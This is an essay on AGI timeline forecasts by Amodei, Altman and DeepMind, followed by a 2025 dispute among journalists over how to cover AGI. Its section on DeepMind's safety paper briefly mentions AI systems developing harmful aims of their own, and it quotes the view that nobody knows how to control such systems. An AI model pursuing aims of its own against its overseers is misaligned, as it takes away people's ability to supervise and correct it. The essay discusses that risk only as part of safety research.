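So powerful AI, as Amodei defined it, had probably not arrived by early December 2026. That doesn't refute him, because he gave 2026 only as the earliest date. In his next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Fortune (2026) covered in January 2026, he repeated the definition and said that powerful AI could be one to two years away, or considerably further. That made his earliest date 2027, about a year later than before. He also thought there was "a very strong chance" of it within the next few years. Later in 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that it was likely if AI's scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer".

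Amodei bases his confidence mainly on scaling laws, which describe how AI systems improve predictably as companies train them with more computing power. He says these laws have held for over a decade. His other reason is that AI now writes much of Anthropic's code, so each generation of models speeds up work on the next.

In a February 2025 post, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it. If so, each equal step in intelligence costs ten times as much as the one before, and the steady progress that Amodei describes requires exponentially growing investment. Altman expects investors to keep paying because he thinks the value of each step grows even faster than its cost. Amodei concedes that the trend may not continue. Whether it will is probably the most important disagreement between people who expect powerful AI in two years and those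 who expect it in twenty.

### DeepMind's 2030 date

Google DeepMind was more cautious. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 145-page paper it published in April 2025, was "highly uncertain" about timing but called it "plausible" that powerful AI systems would exist by 2030. Nolan's story, *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, presented this as a prediction in its headline but quoted the original wording further down. Shane Legg, a co-author, is more definite than the paper. He has long given 2028 as his median forecast, meaning that he thinks AGI is as likely to come before that year as after it.

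Most of the paper is about preventing harm from misuse, AI systems developing harmful aims of their own, accidents, and conflicts of interest between companies, countries or AI systems. In *Import AI 407*, Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, picked out the assumptions behind it. AI may exceed human intelligence, so people will have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. AI may also speed up its own development by automating AI research. DeepMind did not, however, expect enormous jumps between one model and the next. Clark noted that Anthropic expected such systems sooner, by late 2026 or early 2027.

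Critics faulted the paper for opposite reasons. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of AI, called it an "admirable effort" but said much more was needed, because AGI could arrive at almost any time and nobody knew how to control it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told TechCrunch that AGI was too loosely defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically". (Wiggers was TechCrunch's AI editor at the time, but Nolan doesn't name the reporter.) Marcus doubted that systems based on large language models could match people in every area, because they lack common sense and need far more examples to learn from than people do.

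Google told Fortune that its safety measures could apply to more than one definition of AGI, and that a strict definition wasn't central to its argument. That is reasonable for the safety measures, since a company can protect a model from thieves without deciding whether the model is AGI. But it is a poor defense of the 2030 forecast, which nobody can check without a definition.

### The dispute over coverage

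Journalists were arguing about the same problem in spring 2025. Ezra Klein of the New York Times wrote in March that people from AI companies and government kept telling him AGI would arrive within two or three years. His colleague Kevin Roose thought most people were underestimating AGI. The technology journalist Casey Newton had already warned sceptics against playing down what AI could do, and Joshua Rothman of the New Yorker urged people outside the industry to join the discussion.

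Max Read, a journalist and technology critic, disagreed with much of this in the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Q&A* (2025). He denied that journalists were underestimating AI, and pointed out that the most prominent technology columnists at the biggest papers were not sceptics. His main complaint was that the term AGI has no widely accepted, measurable definition and encourages readers to imagine a single moment when the machine wakes up. He wanted reporters to describe what AI systems do and how people use them, and to keep some distance from the industry's language.

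Read said reporters could drop AGI as a framework and still write that the technology is powerful. His position and Roose's are more compatible than they sound, since people may underestimate AI, as Roose argues, even if "AGI is coming" is a bad way to tell them, as Read argues.

Read also thought that talk of AGI helped companies raise money, and that it helped Altman in particular because OpenAI could leave its deal with Microsoft once its board declared AGI. The Microsoft argument was good in April 2025 but became weaker in October, when the companies agreed to let a panel check the declaration. It no longer applies if the clause ended in April 2026, though companies still have an incentive to impress investors.

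The results of late 2026 support Roose more than Read on how much attention AI deserved. Read had doubted that people would look back on AI as the most important story of the time, and he compared the excitement with the failed promises of cryptocurrency, but cryptocurrency never produced anything like the spanning tree algorithm. Read's advice about language has held up, though. Klein's sources expected AGI within two or three years, and anyone checking that forecast in 2028 will have to guess what they meant by the term.

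CJR doesn't mention Wiggers, and it's impossible to tell which side he was closer to without his TechCrunch articles. Dropping the word AGI would not have been enough to satisfy Read. Altman has moved on to the singularity, which is just as hard to measure. Amodei also avoids the word AGI, but he replaced it with a list of abilities that a reporter can compare with what the machines do.
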